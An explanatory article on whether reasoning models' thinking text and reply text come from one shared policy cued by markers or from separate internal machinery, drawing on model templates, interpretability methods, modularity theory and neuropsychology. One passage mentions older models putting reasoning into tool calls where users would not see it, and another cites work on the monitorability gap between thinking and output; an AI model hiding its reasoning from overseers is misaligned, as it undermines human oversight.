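# How to tell a change of style from a separate speaking system in language models

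## Thinking text, reply text and the competing hypotheses

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work before it answers. Given a hard sum, it first writes trial steps, checks and corrections, and then a reply for the user, which is usually shorter and tidier. The two passages read differently, and there is more than one possible explanation. The same machinery may produce both and adjust its style to a label in the text. Or training may have built separate machinery for communicating with a reader, which an experimenter could change or damage while leaving the machinery for thinking largely intact.

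Both explanations have to fit the way these models generate text. A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the probability of each possible next token given all the text so far, where θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Software then draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. This process does not change when the thinking ends. The request, the thinking and the reply form one sequence, and the model uses the same weights to generate every token of the thinking and the reply.

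### One sequence, divided by markers

A marker is the token or template text that indicates to the model which part of its output it is in, and the labelled parts are called channels. The simplest markers are a pair of think tags that open and close the thinking passage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how a model learned to use them. A prompt template specified reasoning inside think tags and an answer inside answer tags, and training rewarded the correct format and the correct answer equally.

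In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the closing tag is a single token, number 151668 in the vocabulary. The code in Qwen's *Quickstart* separates the channels by finding the last occurrence of that token in the output. It treats everything up to that point as thinking content and the rest as the reply.

OpenAI's two downloadable gpt-oss models use more explicit labels. Each message opens with a header that names a channel: analysis for the chain of thought (the reasoning text), commentary for most tool calls, and final for the answer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the channels indicate the "intended visibility" of a message. In an example from OpenAI's guide to the format, a user asks for 2 + 2. The model writes the analysis label and a note that the user wants simple arithmetic, then an end-of-message token, then the final label and the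 line "2 + 2 = 4." It generates the labels itself, as it generates any other token. The commentary channel sometimes carries a preamble, a short plan of action meant for the user, so some user-facing text appears outside the final channel.

Qwen3 is also a hybrid model, which can write a thinking passage before replying (think mode) or reply directly (no-think mode). The mode is controlled through the chat template, the script that converts a conversation into the model's input text. When a developer sets the argument enable_thinking to false, the template starts the response with an opening think tag, blank space and a closing think tag, so the first token the model generates comes after a closed thinking block. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) shows the code that does this and compares it with the template of QwQ, an earlier Qwen model. QwQ's template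 always inserted the opening tag, which forced a thinking passage.

Other families put the signal elsewhere. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists template settings for several current models. GLM-4.6V-Flash takes a no-think flag at the end of the user's message, while Qwen3.8-27B has a reasoning setting in the system turn, the block of instructions before the conversation. A researcher comparing activations across modes needs to know where the signal is, because the two inputs differ from that point on.

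Some model pairs share a name but not weights. Qwen later released Qwen3-Instruct-2507, which runs only in no-think mode, and Qwen3-Thinking-2507, which runs only in think mode. Differences between these two models may come from any part of their separate training.

### Parts, training and interventions

All these models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In both gpt-oss models, this vector holds 2,880 numbers. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, drawing more from some positions than others. This is how a marker, or a thinking passage thousands of tokens back, can affect the reply. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, transforming its vector and adding the result back to the stream. In gpt-oss-120b,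 they hold 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion weights.

The phrase "same weights" also needs care with gpt-oss, because different tokens can use different weights in its MLP layers. Each MLP layer in the larger model has 128 alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token. The router and the set of experts are the same for every token, but each token uses only about 5.1 billion weights. Reply tokens could in principle go to different experts from thinking tokens, even though the model's makers built it as a single system.

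After a base model has learned from general text, two further kinds of training shape its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights to make the tokens of example responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. DeepSeek's method drew 16 responses to each question and gave response i the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r), where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 rewards. The advantage applies to the whole response, including the thinking passage.

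According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen's larger hybrid models learned to think before replying, and a later round of supervised fine-tuning on mixed examples added direct replies. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that the smaller models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, acquired both modes by distillation, which trains a small model to match the outputs of a large one. An experiment on Qwen3-8B therefore examines a switch between modes that the model learned by imitation.

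Researchers use a few interventions to study a model's internals. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) during generation to change its behaviour. The vector is often a difference-in-means direction, the average activation in one condition minus the average in another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used steering to make models backtrack more or less often and express more or less uncertainty. Patching replaces an activation with its value from another run or another model to test what that activation causes. Ablation removes or silences a component, such as one attention head, to see which abilities get worse.

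A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of features and rewrites each of a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. A person can interpret many of these features. A feature may be active in replies without affecting them, so showing that it has an effect requires steering, patching or ablation.

### Two contrasts

Studies in this area make two comparisons, and "thinking against not thinking" could describe either. Some compare the thinking passage with the reply within one response. Others run the same request in think mode and in no-think mode, where a researcher can compare the replies alone or everything the model wrote.

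| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs besides the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking passage against reply, one response | Weights, request | Position in the sequence; the reply has the thinking text behind it; searching against reporting |
| Reply in think mode against reply in no-think mode | Weights, request, channel | Only one reply has thinking text behind it; often length |
| Whole output in think mode against whole output in no-think mode | Weights, request | All of the above, and far more text on one side |

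*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared only the replies, removing any thinking block before scoring. It used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a script can check, such as a ban on commas. Across five sizes of Qwen3, think mode lowered the share of prompts passed by between 0.55 and 3.52 percentage points, while 10 to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. The loss was largest for rules about exact local form, at 8.5 points. Among pairs of replies of similar length, that loss shrank to roughly 2 points, so much of the apparent effect of thinking was associated with a change in length.

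A comparison of the two modes should also hold sampling settings constant. Qwen recommends different settings for each mode, so a study that follows its advice changes both the mode and the sampling. Senthil Kumar avoided this by taking the most probable token in both modes, but Qwen warns against doing that in think mode, where it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition.

Comparing whole outputs is also difficult because no-think outputs can contain reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, had another language model judge outputs from three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics and science questions, and the judge found reasoning in 92 to 100% of the no-think outputs. The criterion was generous, since a worked solution written for a student could meet it. Still, a no-think output is plainly not a pure sample of speech to a reader, because it includes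 whatever reasoning the task needs in the channel meant for replies. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on teaching models to reason better, used no-think mode for all its training and evaluation, so every reasoning step it improved was in the reply channel.

For these reasons, a result on one contrast does not carry over to the other. A direction in the residual stream that separates think mode from no-think mode may track how much deliberation is still to come. That would reveal little about addressing a reader, since the reply goes to the same reader in both modes. A direction that separates thinking passages from the replies that follow them may track whether the model has already reached an answer. In no-think mode, a reply can begin before the model has done any work, so the start of that reply could look like thinking text along this direction. Ruling out such explanations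 requires testing on both contrasts.

### Three hypotheses

**Channel-conditioned style** is the hypothesis that one shared policy (a mapping from context to next-token probabilities) writes both the thinking text and the reply, and that the marker only changes how it writes. Language models already change register on slight cues. For example, they write in the style of a letter after a salutation and in the style of a programmer's note after a comment sign. A think tag would be another such cue. Ronacher (2026) supports this hypothesis in *What Is Reasoning*, arguing from the formats that reasoning traces "really are just text", that a parser routes them, and that where they go is "a learned convention". As evidence, Ronacher mentions older models that, with thinking switched off, put their reasoning into command-line tool calls, where no user would see it.

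Qwen's budget control suggests the same thing. When a thinking passage reaches a set length, the software inserts a sentence about limited time, followed by a closing tag, and the model writes a reply from its unfinished reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that nobody explicitly trained this ability. A shared policy would easily explain it, but so could a separate system that drew on whatever thinking text was in the context.

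The hypothesis of a **separate speaking system** is that a model has internal machinery for communicating with a reader, which can be changed or damaged largely independently of its machinery for thinking. The best argument for it is that training has rewarded replies and thinking differently. On reasoning tasks, DeepSeek scored the first version of its model on the final answer and the format, but not on the content of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that, for helpfulness, the company scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. OpenAI did not train the chain of thought of gpt-oss to the safety standards of its final output, and its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to show users a summary instead. Training thus put more pressure on replies than on thinking passages to be useful and presentable, and a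 reliable marker shows where that pressure begins. If dedicated machinery forms anywhere, one would expect it to form under these conditions.

DeepSeek's account also weakens the argument. The helpfulness score was based only on the summary, but the update raised or lowered the probability of the entire response. The harmlessness score covered the reasoning as well. Another reward favoured thinking text that kept to one language, because people find it more readable, so training shaped the thinking text somewhat for readers too. The preference-based rewards ran only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage. That is a short time to develop new mechanisms, though it may be enough for the model to start using existing ones.

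The **shared core with a gate** hypothesis lies between the two. The channels share most of their machinery, and a small component that responds to the marker selects which parts are used. Research on how base models turn into reasoning models makes this plausible. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a steering vector for backtracking that was extracted from a base model. Adding the vector caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model, even though the representation existed before reasoning training.

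*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested the idea with a hybrid model. A base model generates the text, while a classifier taken from a thinking model decides when to add steering vectors for particular reasoning behaviours. If the hybrid recovers the thinking model's performance, that would suggest the thinking model mainly learned when to use abilities the base model already had. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) starts from an earlier finding that trained steering vectors, a very small set of numbers, can match fully fine-tuned models. All three papers compare a base model with a reasoning model, so they don't test either of the two contrasts above. They make it credible that reasoning models use a small gate over a shared core, but leave open whether a marker drives a similar gate when the reply begins.

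The boundaries between the hypotheses are partly a matter of degree. A gate would be hard to tell from two systems if it selected almost entirely different parts for each channel, and would be conditioned style if it altered only word choice. Researchers therefore need to state their criteria for calling a part separate before the evidence can support any of the three hypotheses.

### Separate and communicative

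Calling part of a model a "separate speaking system" implies both that it is separate and that it serves a reader, and evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second. For example, DeepSeek's accuracy reward required final answers to mathematics problems in a fixed form, such as inside a box, so that a program could check them. A model might develop a component that becomes active after the closing think tag and puts the answer in its box. Researchers could ablate this component and see the boxes disappear while the reasoning stayed intact. The component would be specific to the reply, but it would format answers for a checking program rather than for a reader. The same doubt would apply to components that open a heading, suppress the word "wait" or end the message at the right point.

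A component could also serve communication without being separate. For example, a component that represents what the user wants may be active in both the thinking and the reply. In OpenAI's example with 2 + 2, the analysis text begins by restating what the user asked. To show that a reply-specific component serves communication, an experimenter would have to vary the reader, such as a child in one request and a specialist in another, while keeping the required format fixed, and find that the component's activity and its effect on the text change with the reader.

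## What would make part of a network a separate system

Economists, philosophers and psychologists have proposed several criteria for when a part counts as separate, and a component of a language model could meet some of them and fail others. The one that best suits language models is whether an experimenter can change one part without changing the other. Brain researchers have relied on this criterion for decades and have found ways it can lead to wrong conclusions.

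### Weak links between parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Simon (1962) defined separateness by how strongly parts interact. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in a few hours, though one room may still be much warmer than another. After several days, the whole building is nearly the same temperature.

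Suppose a table shows how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference, with cubicles in the same room listed together. The large rates form square blocks along the diagonal, and all the rates outside the blocks are small. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods, it depends only on their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens.

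In a language model, the cubicles could be attention heads and MLP neurons, and r_ij could be the change in component j when a researcher alters component i. A separate speaking system would be a block of components with strong effects on each other and weak effects on the thinking machinery. It might still depend on the thinking in aggregate, for example on the conclusion but not on the steps that led to it. Its components would not have to be in neighbouring layers. Simon observed that researchers identify social groups by who interacts with whom, however far apart people live, and that telephone wires carry strong interactions over long distances.

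The residual stream makes this criterion harder to apply, because it links all the layers. Simon met a similar case in economics, where consumption has strong links to most industries, and loosened the definition slightly to allow for it. Separateness by this criterion is also a matter of degree, since the number of systems that qualify depends on how small a researcher requires ε to be.

Simon expected such systems to be common in nature because they are quicker to assemble. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the telephone rings. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts each. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the other takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Training by gradient descent changes the weights a little at each step and does not lose unfinished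 work, so the parable gives little reason to expect separate parts in a language model. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) cites research on small artificial networks suggesting that specialised sub-networks may develop during learning if short connections have an advantage, which standard transformer training does not give them.

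### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he defended the view that the mind contains fundamentally different kinds of mechanism, and mentioned the apparent difference between language and thought as one motivation for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of a Fodorian module. Among other things, such a module handles only one kind of input, works quickly, and runs whether or not the person wants it to (mandatory operation). The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps, and its outputs are simple. It has its own fixed circuitry in the brain, develops at a typical pace and in a typical order, and fails in typical ways when damaged.

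The remaining feature, informational encapsulation, is the hardest for a speaking system to meet. An encapsulated system can use only a restricted store of information, even when relevant information is available elsewhere in the mind. In some visual illusions, two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. When a language model writes a reply, attention gives it access to the request and the whole thinking passage, and a reply that couldn't use the thinking would be of little use. If "separate speaking system" meant a module in Fodor's sense, the hypothesis would be false almost by definition. Mandatory operation is too easy a test, because most components of a transformer run on every token.

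Other writers have used looser standards. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, based modularity on functional specialisation instead of automatic operation and encapsulation. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, pointed out that a Fodor module is hard-wired, innate and encapsulated, while a module as the psychologist Max Coltheart defined it is none of these. Bullinaria suggested that researchers describe their models without using the word "module". This is sensible for language models too, provided that researchers replace the word with a test.

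### Changing one part without changing the other

Sternberg, a psychologist, proposed such a test. Two parts of a process are modules if and only if it is possible to change each without changing the other. The evidence consists of two manipulations, F and G, and two measures, M_A for part A and M_B for part B. It has to show all of the following:

- F changes M_A.
- F does not change M_B.
- G changes M_B.
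- G does not change M_A.

Suppose a researcher ablates some attention heads. The thinking passages then contain more errors, while readers rate the replies as clearly written as before. The ratings may be too coarse to detect any harm to the replies. A different ablation that lowers the ratings would show that they can detect it. If that ablation also leaves the thinking as accurate as before, the researcher has changed each part without changing the other.

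In a less tidy outcome, F harms both thinking and replies, while G harms only the replies. Sternberg calls this partial modularity and says it is consistent with part A influencing part B but not the reverse. Reasoning models are likely to produce this pattern by default, because the reply reports what the thinking concluded, so an error in the thinking carries over into the reply. For such sequences, Sternberg advises measuring part B's operation separately from the material it receives. A researcher can easily do this with a language model by inserting the same thinking text into the intact and damaged models and comparing the replies. Any difference then comes from how each model turns that text into a reply.

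Half of the required evidence is findings of no change. Sternberg warns against accepting these by default when the data are imprecise, and recommends stating how large a change the experiment could have detected. The findings should also hold generally. If F leaves replies to easy questions unchanged but harms replies to hard ones, the finding of no change may depend on which questions were chosen.

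An experiment can show that two parts are separately modifiable but cannot rule this out, because an untried manipulation might still change one without changing the other. Sternberg allows only that repeated failures should make the proposed division less believable. Channel-conditioned style would therefore gain support slowly, from many failed attempts to find separate parts. A positive result also needs caution. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on a later paper by Sternberg, notes that modular hypotheses imply certain patterns of data, whereas experimenters usually want to reason from the data to the hypothesis.

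Sternberg also distinguishes this method from comparing two tasks. A good manipulation changes how a sub-process works without adding, removing or replacing any sub-process. Switching a hybrid model from think mode to no-think mode removes a whole stage, so comparing the modes is closer to comparing two tasks. Any inference from that comparison to the model's internal parts relies on a theory of what the model does in each mode.

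Research on sleep shows that the two methods can lead to very different conclusions. Experiments that divided a single task into stages found that lack of sleep affected how people identified a stimulus but not how they selected a response. Researchers who compared performance on many tasks concluded that sleepiness affects all cognitive functions. Sternberg suggests that they may have reached this conclusion because every measurable task involves perception. Language models pose the same problem because every task requires them to produce coherent text, so damage to that ability could look like damage to all of their abilities.

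### Aphasia and preserved reasoning

Neuropsychologists infer the parts of the mind from the effects of brain damage. The evidence they value most is a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B and another shows the reverse. Language and reasoning are a relevant example. People with global aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, have almost no ability to understand or produce language. According to *Language and thought are not the same thing* (Fedorenko and Varley, 2016), these patients can still add and subtract, solve logic problems and think about another person's thoughts.

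Those cases show a dissociation in only one direction. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tested both directions in 80 patients with brain lesions. They used brain scans from other people to map the language system and the multiple-demand system, a set of frontal and parietal regions associated with solving new problems. They measured how much of each patient's lesion fell within each system. The amount of damage to the multiple-demand system predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but the amount of damage to the language system did not. The pattern was reversed for verbal fluency. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do we need language to think?* (2018) describes the result as a double dissociation. The result has the form that Sternberg requires,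 with the two kinds of damage as F and G, although the lesions occurred naturally rather than in a controlled experiment.

Other researchers have found impaired reasoning in people with aphasia. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?*, a review, describes studies by Juliana Baldo and co-workers in which stroke patients with worse comprehension and naming also did worse on non-verbal tests of card sorting and pattern completion. People with aphasia had particular trouble with patterns that required reasoning about relations. Such a correlation could arise because larger strokes damage both systems. Woolgar and colleagues' method has the strength of measuring the damage to each system separately.

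Part of the dispute is over which patients provide a fair test. Baldo and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, argue that many "severe" cases with intact reasoning had mainly lost grammar. Those patients could still match single words to pictures well above chance, and may have kept some inner speech. Patients with a deeper loss of language reasoned poorly. A later study, described in MIT's *Separating logic and language*, tried to take language out of the test. Two patients with severe impairments in both understanding and producing language had to work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as reversing the digits, and apply it to new lists.

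The example shows what pattern of evidence to look for in language models, but it is a poor guide to what the parts would be. A reasoning model's thinking passage is also language, so damage to the model's grammar would spoil both the thinking passage and the reply. The brain's language system is therefore not the counterpart of a speaking system. The counterpart of aphasia with preserved reasoning would be a model that still reaches correct answers in its thinking passage but writes replies that readers cannot use, even when it has a sound thinking passage to work from.

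### A double dissociation without modules

Double dissociations can occur without separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged a small artificial network that reads words aloud and found that it could lose either concrete or abstract words, even though it had no separable components for the two.

Two patients had shown this pattern. According to Bullinaria, CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The network, which Plaut had built with Tim Shallice, converts spelling into meaning and then meaning into pronunciation. It has 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with layers of 10 hidden units in between. "Clean-up" units, also in layers of 10, adjust an approximate meaning or pronunciation towards one the network has learned.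 Plaut and Shallice trained it on 40 words, giving the concrete words more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed concrete words. Concrete words make more use of clean-up because their meanings are richer, and abstract words rely more on the direct connections. Both kinds of word use the same parts of the network, but to different degrees. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size varied in their effects, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single patient.

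Bullinaria accepts the simulation and sees little to dispute except whether to call the two damaged locations modules. He is more concerned with other ways damage can mislead, several of which apply to language models.

In a small network, a single connection's contribution to a unit can be larger than the unit's total input, because other connections partly cancel it. Removing that connection then changes the output drastically, and dissociations appear in arbitrary directions. This happened often in a network with 30 hidden units and rarely in one with 100 trained on the same task. Language models are far larger, but their size doesn't fully prevent the problem. In gpt-oss-120b, for example, removing one of the few experts that process a token could remove a large share of its layer's contribution.

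Two abilities may draw on a single resource at different rates, so that light damage mainly harms one and heavy damage mainly harms the other. Two patients can then have opposite weaknesses without any separate modules, but the less damaged patient does better on both tasks. This does not explain the patients CAV and PW, because CAV did better than PW on abstract words and worse on concrete ones. An ablation study of thinking and replies should likewise produce two damaged models that each beat the other on one of the two abilities.

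**Amount of training.** Damage to a network does less harm to items that appeared more often in training. In a study by Virginia Marchman, a damaged network kept irregular past tenses better than regular ones, apparently because the irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often. Bullinaria found that regularity and frequency together can produce even a strong double dissociation in a fully distributed network. Thinking passages are usually much longer than replies, so they could survive damage better simply because the model has had more training on them.

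The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a general rule for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation is informative if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. In a language model, a double dissociation between thinking and speaking would show some specialisation, because it would rule out the view that every component matters equally to both. Plaut's network shows that such specialisation can come from how heavily each ability uses shared parts. Unlike neuropsychologists, researchers who study language models can choose the lesion, undo it, vary its strength and repeat the experiment on the same model with thousands of prompts.

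### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

If damage can mislead, it may seem safer to collect more text. But no amount of text from an undamaged model can decide between one system and two. Let π_0(y | x) be the probability of the next token y after context x in the thinking channel, and π_1(y | x) the same for the reply channel. For a marker c equal to 0 in the thinking and 1 in the reply, one function covers both:

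π(y | x, c) = (1 − c) π_0(y | x) + c π_1(y | x)

This works for any two policies, however different. It also works in reverse, since fixing c in a single function yields two policies. So a pair of complete networks with a switch between them could produce exactly the same text as one network that reads the marker. They would differ in how they compute the text and in how training or damage changes them.

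For example, suppose a hidden state h, a pair of numbers, represents what the model has computed so far, and c is the channel, either 0 or 1. The shared model adds a vector v to h when c = 1 and then applies the same matrix W in both channels, so its output is W(h + cv). The separate model has a matrix for each channel and outputs W_c h. Let v = (1, −1), let W and W_0 be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and let W_1 swap the two numbers.

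| Hidden state h | Marker c | Shared model | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (3, 0) | 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 1 | (4, −1) | (0, 3) |

An observer who saw only h = (1, 2) could not tell the models apart. The new state (3, 0) distinguishes them, but only because each has a known, simple form. A separate model whose second channel had its own identity matrix and offset of (1, −1) would match the shared model at every hidden state. New inputs can therefore be evidence against a specific proposal about how a model works, but not against every proposal of that kind.

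Suppose a developer trains either model for one step on the reply channel at h = (1, 2), adjusting only the matrices. In the shared model, W receives the input x = h + v = (2, 1). If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output and η is the step size, the step changes W by −η g xᵀ, which changes the output for any input x′ by −η g (x · x′). For the reply, x · x = 5. For the thinking channel at the same hidden state, the input is (1, 2), and (2, 1) · (1, 2) = 4, so the thinking output changes by 4/5 as much as the reply output, in the same direction. In the separate model, the step changes only W_1, so the thinking output does not change.

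Transfer can be absent from a shared model and present in one with separate parts, so it is not a conclusive test of separation. If v = (−5, 0) in the shared model, the reply input becomes (−4, 2). Since (−4, 2) · (1, 2) = 0, training the reply channel no longer changes the thinking output at this hidden state, even though the model still has only one matrix. Testing at another state can reveal the connection. At h = (3, 0), the same training changes the thinking output by 3/5 as much as the trained reply output, in the opposite direction. In a model with separate parts, transfer can occur if earlier layers common to both channels compute h, because training the reply also adjusts those layers and so changes the thinking.

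**Damage.** The shared model can produce a double dissociation. With v = (1, −1) again and h = (1, 2), adding (1, −2) to the top row of W changes the thinking output from (1, 2) to (−2, 2) and leaves the reply at (2, 1). Adding (2, −1) to the original top row leaves the thinking output at (1, 2) and changes the reply to (5, 1). A researcher who used only this test prompt would find everything on Sternberg's list, even though the model has only one matrix. At h = (3, 0), however, each of these changes alters both outputs.

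This failure is general because the reply outputs across all hidden states fully determine W, so any change to the shared model that alters its thinking also alters at least one reply. Changing v, however, alters the replies and leaves all the thinking intact. In this simple model, only the one-way dissociation can hold across all inputs, which is a good argument for Sternberg's requirement that a result be general.

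**Separate parts within one set of weights.** One matrix can hold two systems. Joining W_0 and W_1 side by side gives a matrix with four columns, and the marker can determine whether h is multiplied by the first two columns or the last two. The outputs and the effects of training are the same as before. A transformer could do something similar if its thinking and its replies used non-overlapping directions of the residual stream. A network built as a single system could therefore, in principle, contain separate ones.

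A shared core with a gate can be modeled as a mixture of the two designs. Let the output be aWh + bW_c h, where both channels use W, the marker sets W_c to W_0 or W_1, and a² + b² = 1. A training step on the reply at some h changes the thinking output at the same h by a² times as much as it changes the reply output. If a² = 0.9, 90% of the change transfers, though the marker still selects a distinct component. As a² falls from 1 to 0, the model moves from fully shared to fully separate with no natural boundary, much as Simon's rooms become more independent as their walls insulate better.

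### What the three hypotheses predict

The table below applies these results to the kinds of evidence researchers can collect. Decodability means a simple classifier can identify which channel a model is writing in from its activations. All three hypotheses predict it. Even the shared toy model adds v to its hidden state, which a classifier can detect. Feature overlap is how much the same sparse autoencoder features are active in both channels. It needs some allowance for subject matter, because a thinking passage and its reply are usually about the same problem.

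The ablation predictions assume that the researcher holds the thinking text fixed when measuring the reply. The transfer predictions assume tests on many different requests. The toy example provides no evidence about whether a separate part serves a reader.

| Evidence | Channel-conditioned style | Shared core with a gate | Separate speaking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | High | High | High |
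| Feature overlap | High; differences mostly in features for tone, length and layout | High, apart from a small set of features that respond to the marker | Low for features involved in addressing a reader; many active only in replies |
| Ablation | Damage that harms one channel's abilities also harms the other's | Removing the gate makes the channels read alike; both abilities survive | Some ablations harm only thinking and others harm only replies, across many prompts |
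| Transfer | Large in both directions | Large when training changes the core; small when it changes only the gate | Small in both directions, apart from effects through common early layers |
| Novel inputs | The marker shifts style in a familiar way, and a new skill appears in both channels | As for conditioned style, unless an unusual marker or context fails to operate the gate | One channel may cope with a new kind of request or reader while the other fails |

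## How the text of the two channels differs, and why

The thinking searches for an answer and the reply reports it, so the two would read differently even if a model wrote both in the same way. To find out how much of the difference comes from the channel, researchers have to get a model to reason in both channels and compare the reasoning.

### Reasoning inside and outside the thinking channel

*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares the text of the thinking channel with reasoning that the researchers elicited in the visible output of six open and proprietary reasoning models. The two kinds of reasoning repeatedly differed in a small set of features: comments on how to construct the reply, a self-talk register, verification, exploratory backtracking, and signposted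 structure (explicit labels for the stages of an argument). For some models, a classifier could tell them apart with more than 90% accuracy using only one or two of these features.

High accuracy shows that two kinds of text differ reliably, but it is little evidence of how different the processes behind them are. A single habit, such as opening sentences with "wait" in one channel only, could be enough to produce high accuracy. The comparison is also imperfectly matched, because a model usually has to be asked to reason in its visible output, and the request itself may lead it to write a tidy explanation.

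In the paper, classifiers trained on other model families did poorly on Anthropic's Claude models. This suggests that the habits that mark thinking text vary between families, and a family's training probably determines many of them. The gap between the two kinds of reasoning also widened on harder problems and when reasoning materially changed the final answer. A marker that only set the tone would produce a more constant gap. One shared policy could still produce the widening if it searches more on hard problems and the marker makes open searching more likely.

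### Checking in the thinking, recall and calculation in the reply

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) examines what each step of a text does rather than how it sounds. Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education, sorts thinking into six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Restating a number from the problem counts as remembering, carrying out a calculation as applying, and checking a result as evaluating.

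They gave 3,138 mathematics problems to seven models: DeepSeek-R1, three smaller models distilled from it, two Qwen3 thinking models and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The set had 1,319 grade-school problems, 1,319 similar ones with larger numbers, and 500 competition problems. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, divided each text into steps, starting a new step whenever the operation changed, and assigned each step a level.

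Two people then labelled 1,633 of the steps. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was about 0.92 and 0.91 between Llama and each person, and 0.89 between the two people. These figures cover only the labels. One of the researchers checked how Llama had divided 50 samples into steps, but the percentages still depend on where Llama placed the boundaries.

Evaluating made up 18.8% of the steps in thinking passages and 5.4% of the steps in replies. Applying, such as calculation, made up 33.9% of thinking steps and 44.9% of reply steps. Remembering made up 27.8% of reply steps, about twice its share of thinking steps, so applying and remembering together accounted for nearly three quarters of the steps in replies. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues regard these differences as expected, because a reply presents a concise solution while a thinking passage resembles a person thinking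 aloud.

In their data, the mix of steps also changed greatly without a change of channel. Evaluating was close to zero at the start of a thinking passage. By the end, it made up about half of the steps in the two Qwen3 models. Remembering started at roughly 20 to 45% of steps in most models and fell sharply within the first fifth of the passage. These changes are larger than the 13-point difference in evaluating between thinking and replies, and they occurred with no marker in between. There is little need to repeat a completed check in the reply, so the stage of the work could explain much of the difference between channels.

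The models also differed widely. Evaluating ranged from 9.3% of thinking steps in the distilled Llama model to 25.6% in the larger Qwen3 model. In Phi-4-reasoning, remembering made up 28.4% of the thinking, slightly more than in the average reply. This model often ended its thinking by repeatedly restating the answer and the format it was about to use. Removing its system prompt barely changed the result. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues suggest several causes in its training, including a different teacher model and the lack of a reinforcement learning stage that rewards correct outcomes, but they did not test them. Its thinking still differed from the average reply in other ways, with more evaluating (12.7% against 5.4%) and less applying (26.9% against 44.9%).

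### Self-talk without deliberation, and in replies

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested whether words such as "wait" appear only when a model is reconsidering its answer. If they did, self-talk would be a by-product of deliberation. The researchers gave mathematics and science questions to Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and a Gemma 4 model. They counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among the first three words, both before and after the commitment boundary, the point in the thinking at which the model has settled on its answer.

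"Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent of these words on both sides of the boundary. "Let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary in two of the models, but not in Qwen3-14B. Self-talk is therefore partly a writing style that continues after the model has stopped updating its answer, which weakens the case for treating it as a sign of separate thinking machinery.

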